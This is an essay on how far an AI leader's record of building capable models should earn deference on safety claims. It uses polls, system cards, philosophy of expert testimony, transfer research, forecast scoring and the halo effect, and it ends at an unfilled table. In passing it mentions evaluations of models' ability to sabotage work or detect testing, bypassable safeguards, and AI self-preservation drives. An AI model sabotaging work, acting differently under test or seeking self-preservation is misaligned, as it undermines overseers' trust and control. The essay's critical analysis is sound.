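# When a Track Record in Building AI Should Earn Deference on Safety

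## What are we asked to believe when an AI leader says a system is safe?

The leaders of the companies that train the most capable AI models often tell the public how safe or dangerous their systems are. In September 2026 most Americans did not trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 45 per cent of US adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had not so much, 21 per cent had some and 3 per cent had a lot. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covered a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, in which nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm. Britain looks similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of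 the AI giants.

Some of this distrust is suspicion that the companies play danger down, but some is suspicion that they exaggerate it. When four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google) endorsed a possible pause in AI development in mid-September, critics did not believe them. Olson (2026) collected the critics' reasons in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Anthropic's leaders were warning that their product might destroy humanity while preparing to raise $100 billion from investors. Many of the organisations that study AI safety employ former staff of the companies. White House officials suspected the leading firms of wanting rules that would freeze their lead in place. Olson is a reporter summarising the views of investors, executives and officials, so the article is evidence of what influential critics think, not of how many people agree with them. It still helps in interpreting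 the polls, because someone who thinks the companies hide the danger and someone who thinks they inflate it can give a pollster the same answer.

General distrust is also a poor guide to any particular claim, since a company that people distrust can still report a test result correctly. AI leaders also have experience building the systems, which most of their critics lack. A *capability record* is a person's or company's past success at making AI more powerful, or at predicting how powerful it would become. A *safety judgement* is a claim about whether an AI system is or will be dangerous, whether protections suffice, or how much risk is acceptable. To *defer* to someone is to give their judgement weight because it is theirs, beyond the weight of the reasons they offer. How far should a capability record lead other people to defer on safety?

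### What the companies do, and why outsiders rely on them

An AI company makes a model by running huge amounts of text, code and other data through a network of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the network performs well. Further training turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so even its makers have to test it to learn what it can do. The company then decides whether to release the model and sell access to it.

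Capability work makes a model able to do more. Safety work means finding out whether the model could cause serious harm, through its own behaviour or through a user's misuse of it, and making that harm less likely. Companies report much of both in a *system card*, a long document that accompanies a new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 begins with an assessment of capabilities, followed by safety evaluations that test safeguards, honesty, the model's ability to sabotage work, and whether it can tell that it is being tested. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, mentions that the card runs to more than 200 pages.

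Even a long system card can be hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets, or model configurations that the public cannot buy. Similar practices are common across the industry, and Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google on some points. Outside evaluators with special access can check some of what the public cannot, but other readers have no way to rerun these tests.

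### Five kinds of safety claim

A chief executive who says "our new model is safe to release" is probably making five claims, each of which needs different evidence: that staff tested the model and found little wrong, that the safeguards will hold, that nothing terrible will follow, that any remaining risk is worth running, and that the company will act if problems appear.

*Measurements of a present model* report what someone counted or observed. By Anthropic's figures, one of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 triggered in 0.03 per cent of queries. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, many users thought the true rate was much higher and worried that the safeguard was quietly spoiling answers about machine learning. A second person with the same logs and the same definition of "triggered" could settle the matter by recounting, but the company holds the logs.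 Some statements that look like measurements also contain a judgement. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" (alignment being the match between what a model pursues and what its makers intend). A second tester could repeat the observations, but "concerning" depends on a standard that Anthropic chose.

*Claims that a safeguard works* are easier to refute than to confirm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but the underlying model can still do those tasks. One person who gets a blocked task done shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. If a hundred people try and fail, that is some evidence that the safeguards work, but how much depends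 on their skill, their time and how hard they tried.

Forecasts about future systems can only be checked later, and only if they were definite. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without smart and speedy intervention. The absence of a disaster would not refute this warning, because governments might have intervened or the damage might still be to come. Elsewhere in the essay he was more specific, writing that the point at which one generation of AI autonomously builds the next "may be only 1–2 years away" (quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). That means January 2028 at the latest, but "may be" commits him to very little if the date passes.

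*Judgements of acceptable risk* are different again, because no later event can simply prove them right. Even if nothing goes wrong, the risk may not have been worth taking. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It released the model anyway. The estimate that the risk is low can be disputed with evidence, but whether it is low enough is a judgement about what the benefits are worth and who may impose a danger on whom. Critics can show that such a judgement rests on factual errors, or that the company has broken its own stated limit. Any further disagreement is about values. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* offers the comparison of an epidemiologist, who knows how a virus spreads but has no special expertise in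 how to balance infection against loneliness or a child's lost schooling.

The last kind of claim is a *promise about conduct*. Anthropic wrote in its first Risk Report, in 2026, that it publishes a system card each time it releases a model. If this is read as a commitment, outsiders can easily check it by looking for a card when the next model is released. A vaguer promise, such as to slow down "if necessary", lets whoever made it decide when it applies. Judging whether a promise is credible also differs from judging a forecast, because the speaker controls the outcome. The listener needs to know whether the company will still want to keep its word when doing so costs money.

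### Replacing your own view, or adding to it

If you decide that an expert deserves some deference, you could let the expert's judgement replace your own reasons on the question, so that you still remember them but stop using them. Philosophers call this the preemption view. On the evidence view, you instead add the expert's judgement to everything else you know. It may be very strong evidence, but your other evidence can still outweigh it.

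The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed preemption as an account of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in a 2012 book. Her version is strong. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of the book, explains that your reason for believing the authority does not depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed something else, you would have had reason to believe that instead.

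Raz's argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose you and an expert disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the expert is right in three out of four such disagreements. If you always defer, you should expect 5 mistakes. If you only lean towards the expert and still go with your own view on 8 of the 20, you should expect to be wrong on 6 of those 8, whereas the expert would be wrong on 2. Your expected total rises from 5 mistakes to 9. Zagzebski adds an experiment with coloured lights. When a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one otherwise, rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to guess green on about three-quarters of the trials, and if their guesses are otherwise random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

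The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that you can't tell which disagreements are the ones where the expert is wrong. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, challenges this assumption. Someone who follows the expert except when they know the expert is wrong will do better than someone who always follows, but they have to keep using their own evidence to do so. Lackey also asks how anyone could recognise an absurd instruction on the preemption view. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, and answers that you would trust your belief about the pills more than your belief in the doctor. To Lackey, this sounds like weighing evidence. Lackey instead compares experts to expert witnesses. Jurors hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict on all the evidence, and there would be little point in having a jury if expert testimony simply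 replaced the jurors' own reasons.

*Preemptive Authority* replies, in defence of preemption, that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject an expert judgement, since some outrageous judgements are true, and that the view has other ways to reject the bad ones. Grundmann's book-length defence of preemption, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), argues that expert testimony can make a layperson's own reasoning unusable for forming a belief. Worsnip thinks something like this is plausible in two situations: when nearly all the experts agree, and when the listener is not competent to assess the evidence, like an untrained person working through raw climate data.

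A chief executive vouching for the company's own model is not an expert consensus. A more basic problem is that Raz starts from a range of cases in which you already *know* the authority errs less than you do. Worsnip points out that this is hard to establish, because checking an expert's record takes some independent way of finding out the truth, and a person who had one would have less need of the expert. Outsiders can check claims about capability by using the model and seeing whether its code runs. It is much less obvious how they could check a string of past judgements about catastrophe. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes being an expert from having authority on a particular question, which depends on how well-founded the person's belief about that question is.

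So the evidence view seems to fit AI leaders better, and it leaves room for a great deal of deference. Even complete deference need not mean copying the adviser's belief. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) holds that someone who defers completely should believe roughly what they expect the adviser would believe if she had their extra evidence. An engineer who has seen a failed test that the chief executive has not seen can therefore ask what the chief executive would believe if she had seen it too.

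### Believing and complying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a *theoretical authority*, which gives you a reason to believe something, from a *practical authority*, which gives you a reason to do something. A doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. The law is a practical authority when it requires you to stop at a red light, and you can obey it without believing that crossing would be dangerous.

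In an AI company, the same person often judges whether a system is safe and tells employees what to do. "The model is ready, ship it" contains both a safety judgement and an instruction, and an employee can follow the instruction while doubting the judgement. In the encyclopedia's workplace example, a manager may override an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but may lack the authority to override an objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a legislator might accept every test result a company reports and still vote for rules that the company opposes.

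### How to score a forecaster

If a forecaster states probabilities, we can test their judgement without relying on their reputation by checking their *calibration*, which is how well those probabilities match outcomes. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the things they call 80 per cent likely should happen. Three forecasts are too few to show whether someone is calibrated.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90, 60 and 20 per cent, and only the first happens.

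| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did better, despite a bad miss on the second event.

A forecaster can be better calibrated than a rival and still have a worse (higher) Brier score. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, and scores 0.21. A rival who says 90 per cent before every wet day and 10 per cent before every dry one is slightly underconfident, but scores 0.01.

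We cannot apply either test to "may be only 1–2 years away" because it gives no probability. If Amodei had written that there was a 70 per cent chance of AI autonomously building its successor by January 2028, the squared gap would be 0.09 if it happened and 0.49 if it did not.

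## Does skill at building AI carry over to judging its dangers?

Calculating a Brier score requires past forecasts with probabilities attached. If an AI leader has none on safety questions, outsiders may fall back on the leader's record of building AI. That makes sense only if the skill behind that record also helps in judging danger. Psychologists call this carryover of skill from one task to another *transfer* and have studied it for more than a century.

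### What psychologists have found about transfer

In 1901 two psychologists published experiments in which people practised guessing the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after every guess. They got much better at rectangles but improved less on other shapes of a similar size. The skills that carried over were quite specific. For example, one participant seems to have learned to correct for a constant tendency to err in one direction, which helped with every shape. The psychologists concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two tasks share elements.

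Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) calls this the common-elements theory. If it is right, *near transfer* between closely related tasks should be common, and *far transfer* between loosely related ones, such as mathematics and Latin, should be rare.

A shared element can be a principle as well as a habit. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes a 1941 experiment in which Cincinnati schoolboys fired BB guns at a target under water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it appeared to be. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had heard an explanation of refraction needed fewer shots than the others. But people often miss a shared principle when the subject changes. In a 1980 experiment, people read a story in which a military problem was solved, then tried a medical puzzle with the same structure. Many did not apply the solution without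 a hint. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number, including a boy who answered 36 and said the problem was easy because he only had to add.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, break down how far learning transfers into nine dimensions. Three concern what a person transfers: the type of skill, the type of improvement, and how much the person has to remember. The other six compare the old setting with the new one: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social situation, and the medium. They thought it was misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because studies that differ in so many ways don't measure the same thing.

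By this scheme, judging a model's dangers is close to building it in some respects and far from it in others. The model and the office stay the same, but the purpose changes. A capability team wants to know whether the model can do a task, while a safety team also has to ask what it will do when somebody tries to misuse it.

The most thorough tests of far transfer measure whether training in something like chess or music makes people better at other things. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of general cognitive ability, but clever people may be more likely to take up chess. Sala and Gobet therefore pooled experiments that compared trained children with others. The table gives the average gain in other skills, in standard deviations.

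| Training | All studies | Compared with children who did nothing new | Compared with children who did another new activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A gain of 0.34 would lift an average child to about the 63rd percentile, but the gains nearly vanish in the last column, which compares trained children with children who did another new activity. That comparison is fairer because any new activity can excite children and raise their expectations. Near transfer was much stronger in this kind of comparison, where training in working memory (holding information in mind while using it) improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

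Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later combined 14 meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people, including adults. Average far transfer was 0.12 before corrections, but 0.00 when they kept only studies with the stricter comparison and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. They also found almost no real variation between types of training, which partly answers Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single number, at least for training programmes of this kind.

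The effect of music lessons is still in dispute. Sala and Gobet put it at about zero in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020). Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the same data in *Near and far transfer* and got an effect of 0.234. They argued that the earlier analysis had left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. *Cognitive enrichment through art* reports a similar figure, 0.26, from a meta-analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues of children learning an instrument. The true effect may be small rather than zero.

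None of these experiments tested AI engineers, and the training involved was fairly short, whereas AI leaders have spent years working on the kind of system they are judging. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that building AI improves a person's judgment in general. AI leaders, like the chess players, may have been unusually able to begin with. If so, they deserve the same credit as any equally able person who has studied the question, and their success at building AI matters only as evidence of that ability.

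### The knowledge behind a safety judgement

If transfer depends on shared elements, we need to know what building AI and judging its dangers have in common. A safety judgement can draw on at least five sorts of knowledge: how companies train models, how to measure what a model does, how attackers behave, how organisations fail, and which risks people will accept. Builders need to know about training, and they usually know a lot about measurement because they can't improve a model without testing it. Capability work doesn't require the other three, although some builders may have learned about them elsewhere.

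The next table applies this to the five kinds of safety claim. Its entries are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and someone who has worked in an AI company might well change a few of them.

| Kind of claim | What it shares with capability work | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of a present model | How companies train models; most of how to measure behaviour | How to tell whether a model acts differently during a test |
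| A safeguard works | How the company trained the safeguard, and on which examples | How attackers behave, and how long they keep trying |
| Forecast about future systems | How fast capabilities are likely to grow | How users, attackers, companies and governments will respond |
| Judgement of acceptable risk | Part of the estimate of how likely harm is, and of the benefits | Which risks people accept, and who may impose them on whom |
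| Promise about conduct | What keeping the promise would cost in time and staff | How organisations behave under pressure |

The skills needed to build AI and to judge its dangers overlap most in measurement, but even there they don't match perfectly. Builders have a motive to find faults in a capability test, because those faults often make a model look worse than they hoped. A team that hopes to release the model has much less reason to look for faults in a safety test, since these often make the model look harmless.

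Forecasts are harder, as one of Geoffrey Hinton's shows. In 2016 Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would soon do the job better. He now warns that AI could endanger civilisation, which some equally eminent researchers deny.

AI did come to radiology, but hospitals still want radiologists. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that help to detect abnormalities, measure tumours and pick out urgent scans, and some that suggest diagnoses. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reported fast-growing demand for radiologists and an average salary of $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reported in November 2026 that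 the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians run the scanners but do not interpret the scans, so their shortage is weaker evidence against Hinton than radiologists' salaries are.

Part of the explanation is that someone has to check what the software finds. Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) quotes Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, as saying that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which detections are false. Wu makes the related point that nobody can safely delegate a task to a machine without understanding the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

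Hinton knew a lot about how quickly image recognition was improving, but his advice also depended on how hospitals work. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, reported that Hinton admits his predictions about jobs were wrong. This was only one forecast, it was about jobs rather than safety, and people remember it because it failed, so we can't use it to judge how often AI pioneers are wrong or whether Hinton's warnings about danger are too strong. But it is a clear case of someone foreseeing how a technology would develop and misjudging its effects.

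### Are AI leaders trespassing?

The philosopher Ballantyne calls experts who pass judgement outside their own field *epistemic trespassers*. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Medical researchers ran studies and concluded that the doses didn't have the effects he claimed. On Ballantyne's account, an expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both.

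AI researchers can trespass even when they talk about AI, though it would be strange to accuse them of it every time. Ballantyne thinks that a lot of trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's because it happens on *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, explaining the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs requires geology and climatology as well as palaeontology. Similarly, whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon depends on what the model knows, how difficult the laboratory work is, and what terrorist groups are able and willing to do.

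Ballantyne argues that an expert who realises a question is hybridized should become less confident unless they have a defence. He considers three. The expert might say that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology. They might also claim that they have conclusive evidence from their own field alone, or that their skills transfer to the other field.

Ballantyne thinks that each of these defences can work but seldom does. You need to know a lot about a field to dismiss it fairly. If one field's evidence settled the question, it would be odd for specialists to keep arguing about it. On transfer, he imagines a classical pianist who claims to be able to play bebop without having studied jazz, and we would ask to hear the pianist play some. An AI leader who says that safety is just good engineering is making a similar claim, and outsiders can ask which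 safety judgements this person has got right. Forecasting tournaments are one place where people can build such a record.

Trespassers may not notice that they are judging matters outside their expertise. Ballantyne cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to be bad at recognising how little they know. If he is right, an AI leader's confidence on a hybridized question is weak evidence that the leader has mastered all the relevant fields.

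Ballantyne thinks experts can still comment on questions that extend into another field. They can learn that field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists began to claim that free will is an illusion. They can answer only their own part of the question, or say what follows *if* specialists in the other field are right. Or they can ask a colleague from that field to test their answer, which Ballantyne compares to an *easement*, a right to cross somebody else's land. An AI executive could do all of this. "If the biologists are right about which step is hardest, our model does not help with it" is a more modest claim than "our model is safe", and more useful because listeners know whom to ask next.

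Some philosophers don't accept the metaphor of trespassing and instead compare experts to neighbouring farmers who often walk onto each other's land and are usually welcome. Fields overlap, and some lie entirely inside others. A blood specialist in charge of a patient can reasonably reject a cancer specialist's advice to do a bone-marrow transplant if the patient can't get the nutrition it requires. An experienced estate agent can spot a mistake in a mortgage document. But the agent has authority only where the two jobs overlap, so listeners have to judge it question by question. A hospital lawyer who helps write the policy on brain death can speak about the criteria for it but shouldn't choose a patient's ventilator settings.

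This account describes AI leaders better and matches the table above. A company's chief scientist can correct a biologist who misunderstands how the company trained a model, but can't settle how hard it is to grow a pathogen.

The blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, raises the separate problem of who decides where one field ends and another begins. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith replies that religion has been Dawkins's main subject for at least a decade, and asks why it should belong to philosophers. He also describes *squatting*, in which a group of people occupy a subject by certifying one another as experts without knowing very much. He accuses string theorists of this, along with a school of macroeconomists whose models, he says, bore little resemblance to reality.

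Smith adds that outsiders can help a lot. He credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci with being right about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the main health authorities were wrong. He also cites an experiment on safety gear that workers avoid because it is uncomfortable. The researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters for solutions, and each group was better at finding novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. But a novel idea can be wrong, and trying out a bad idea about a dangerous model could do far more harm than trying out a bad idea for a knee pad.

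A builder could use Smith's argument against AI safety researchers. Their field is young, and its members largely decide among themselves who counts as an expert. I think this is a good reason to listen to a builder's arguments instead of dismissing them because of who is making them.

Smith's test of a real chemist is the ability to make useful things happen with chemicals on demand. AI builders pass a test like that for capability, but nobody has passed one for predicting catastrophe. If the safety researchers turn out to lack real expertise, outsiders will have fewer people to defer to, but that is not a reason to defer to the builders.

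### What builders know that outsiders do not

The best case for deferring to builders rests more on the evidence they have than on their skill carrying over to safety. AI companies have the logs, the unreleased models, the versions without safeguards and the training runs that went wrong, while outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. A company's count of how often a safeguard triggers, for example, is better evidence than a critic's impression.

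Builders also have hands-on knowledge that is hard to write down. Someone who has spent years getting models to work has seen them fail in ways that theory did not predict. They may notice that a proposed safeguard would break once the company retrained the model, or that an imagined danger requires a model to do something that models are bad at. Wu's point about radiology applies here too, since people who understand a task are better able to notice when a machine gets it wrong.

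One study Ballantyne describes is encouraging for builders. In 1991 the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school seniors fragmentary, conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. If builders are like the historians of other subjects, and safety researchers are like the specialists, builders' views on safety deserve less weight than a specialist's and a good deal more than a layperson's. That seems about right for measurements but much less plausible for judgements of acceptable risk, where knowing how a model works is little help in deciding who should bear the danger.

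AI companies also employ people who work on safety full time. When a chief executive repeats their conclusions, the listener is deferring to the safety team, and the executive's skill at building AI doesn't need to carry over to judging its dangers. This is close to Ballantyne's easement, but it works only if the safety staff represent their field fairly and feel free to object. Even in hospitals, a doctor who is supposed to review a colleague's treatment plan independently may just trust the colleague. A safety team that reports to the person whose plan it is reviewing could easily do the same.

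Private information is also a limited ground for deference because the company can share it. An outside evaluator with the same logs and models would have the same advantage. When a company asks for trust because it has seen the data, outsiders have reason to take its measurements seriously, but also to ask for the data.

### Do AI researchers know the research on safety?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on their familiarity with ideas from safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety.

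One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21 per cent said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. The survey's abstract mistakenly describes the 21 per cent as those who "had heard of" the idea, but the true share must be higher.

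Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

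That may be true, but the survey can't establish it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and knowing the jargon may signal membership in a group that shares the worry. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, more than knew even a little about instrumental convergence. The correlation between knowing that term and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

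Many respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning. Forty-one per cent had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or knew only the name. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others did, so they may overreach when they judge engineering questions, just as builders may when they judge safety. The two groups did agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view held by 77 per cent of all respondents.

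The sample is a more serious problem. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in safety may have been keener to do so. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, and 16 per cent, or at most 18 people, worked in industry. There were even fewer safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field's results are therefore some evidence that a person can publish in machine learning without knowing much about safety research, but they reveal very little about the people who run AI companies. It would be more informative to read what a particular leader has written about safety and see whether they engage with the specialists' arguments.

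## How much credit does success at building deserve, and how much does it get?

Building AI and judging its dangers probably require some of the same skills, so a very successful builder deserves some credit for judgment about safety. A standard result in statistics shows how much.

### The credit a builder deserves

The best estimate is that a builder's safety judgement is *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. Here *z* is how many standard deviations the builder is above average at building AI, and *r* is the correlation between building skill and safety judgement. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 has a *z* of 3 or more. The correlation is 1 if people's standing on one skill always matches their standing on the other, and 0 if the two don't rise or fall together at all.

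Let *x* be a person's skill at building AI and *y* their safety judgement, both scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If we predict *y* by multiplying *x* by a number *b*, the average squared error is 1 − 2*br* + *b*², which is smallest when *b* equals *r*. So unless the correlation is perfect, our best guess about a star builder's safety judgement is closer to average than their skill at building. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean.

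The table works this out for a builder at *z* = 3. The last column also assumes that both skills follow bell curves.

| Correlation (*r*) | Expected safety judgement | Percentile | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 50% |
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 73rd | 27% |
| 0.4 | +1.2 | 88th | 10% |
| 0.6 | +1.8 | 96th | 1% |

These correlations are only illustrations, because the true value for AI is unknown. The research on transfer is a reason not to assume a high one. If the correlation is 0.2, this extraordinary engineer still deserves more credit than a randomly chosen person, but has more than a one-in-four chance of being worse than average at judging danger.

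The value of *r* also affects whom to listen to. Suppose a safety specialist's past judgements place her 1.5 standard deviations above average. She and the builder are level if *r* is 0.5. The builder is the better choice if *r* is 0.6, and the specialist is better by a wide margin if it is 0.2.

The correlation between skill at building AI and understanding of its dangers depends on which people we compare. It may be fairly high across the whole population, since most people know little about either subject. Among people who work on AI, nearly everyone knows the basics, and whatever separates a brilliant builder from a good one may have little to do with understanding the dangers. This smaller group is usually the relevant one, because a person who doubts a chief executive will probably turn to another AI expert rather than to someone outside the field.

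Success is also an imperfect sign of skill. A company can pull ahead because of money, good timing or hundreds of talented engineers. Suppose a leader's success correlates at 0.7 with the leader's own building skill, which in turn correlates at 0.6 with safety judgement. If luck and money have nothing to do with safety judgement, the correlation between success and safety judgement is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. A leader whose success is three standard deviations above average would be at about the 90th percentile for safety judgement, compared with the 96th for a leader whose building skill is that far above average.

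This is only a starting estimate, for a listener who knows nothing else about the builder's judgement of danger. Direct evidence, such as a list of the builder's past safety judgements and how they turned out, should change the estimate. With enough of that evidence, the listener could almost ignore the capability record.

### The halo effect

When they hear a famous person speak, most people let their general impression of the person raise their rating of unrelated qualities instead of doing this sum. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. People behave as if *r* were higher than it is.

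If the true correlation is 0.2 and a listener acts as if it were 0.6, the listener overrates a builder at *z* = 3 by 1.2 standard deviations but a builder at *z* = 1 by only 0.4. The listener therefore overrates the most successful builders the most. The listener also underrates people who are below average at building AI. Someone one standard deviation below average deserves a deduction of 0.2 but gets one of 0.6, which is unfair to a critic who understands the dangers well but has never trained a model.

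The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated on average at 0.67 with flying ability, a very specialised skill. By the formula above, a cadet rated two standard deviations above average for intelligence would on average be rated about one above for physique.

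That looks too high, but correlations like these can't prove a halo exists. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that good qualities may really be correlated. People with pleasant personalities might be better looking on average, in which case a judge who rates them high on both is right. To show that one rating changes another, an experimenter has to alter the first quality and hold the second fixed.

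The experiment used two videotaped interviews of the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm, and said he enjoyed discussion with his students. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one version for about seven minutes. Those who saw the warm version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students' ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in a similar way.

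To check whether he had smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. This suggests that people who could hear him had judged his appearance and mannerisms differently because of what he said.

This effect is stronger than filling in a gap. If we know that someone is kind but know nothing about their honesty, we may guess that they are honest, and that could be reasonable. The students didn't have to guess about the instructor's face, because they could see it. In AI, a listener who knows nothing about a chief executive's judgement of danger may estimate it from the company's success, perhaps with too high an *r*. A listener more strongly affected by the halo will also overestimate how convincing the company's safety tests are. That listener counts the success twice,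 once in deciding how far to trust the executive and again in reading the evidence.

The students didn't notice any of this. Most of those asked said that liking or disliking the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to get it backwards, saying that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we should be suspicious even when honest, disinterested people insist they can judge independently. So it may not help much to ask yourself whether you would believe the same safety report from an unknown company, because you would probably say yes even if the company's reputation had influenced you.

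The halo effect is common but not universal. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* cites research from 11 world regions in which people judged attractive faces to be more intelligent, responsible and trustworthy. But as its title indicates, the effect does not bias every judgement. Judging a likeable teacher's accent is also very different from judging a technical claim, and one might hope that experts reading a technical document would do better than students watching a video.

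### Famous names in peer review

Scientific journals are a good place to test this hope. Before publishing a paper, a journal asks other researchers in the field to review it, and these reviewers have the training and time to judge the work for themselves.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by two real authors at the same university. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both also helped write up the experiment. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison used 313 reviewers who accepted before seeing any author's name, so that Smith's admirers couldn't select themselves into the group that saw his name. These reviewers received manuscripts that were identical except for the name on them.

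| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
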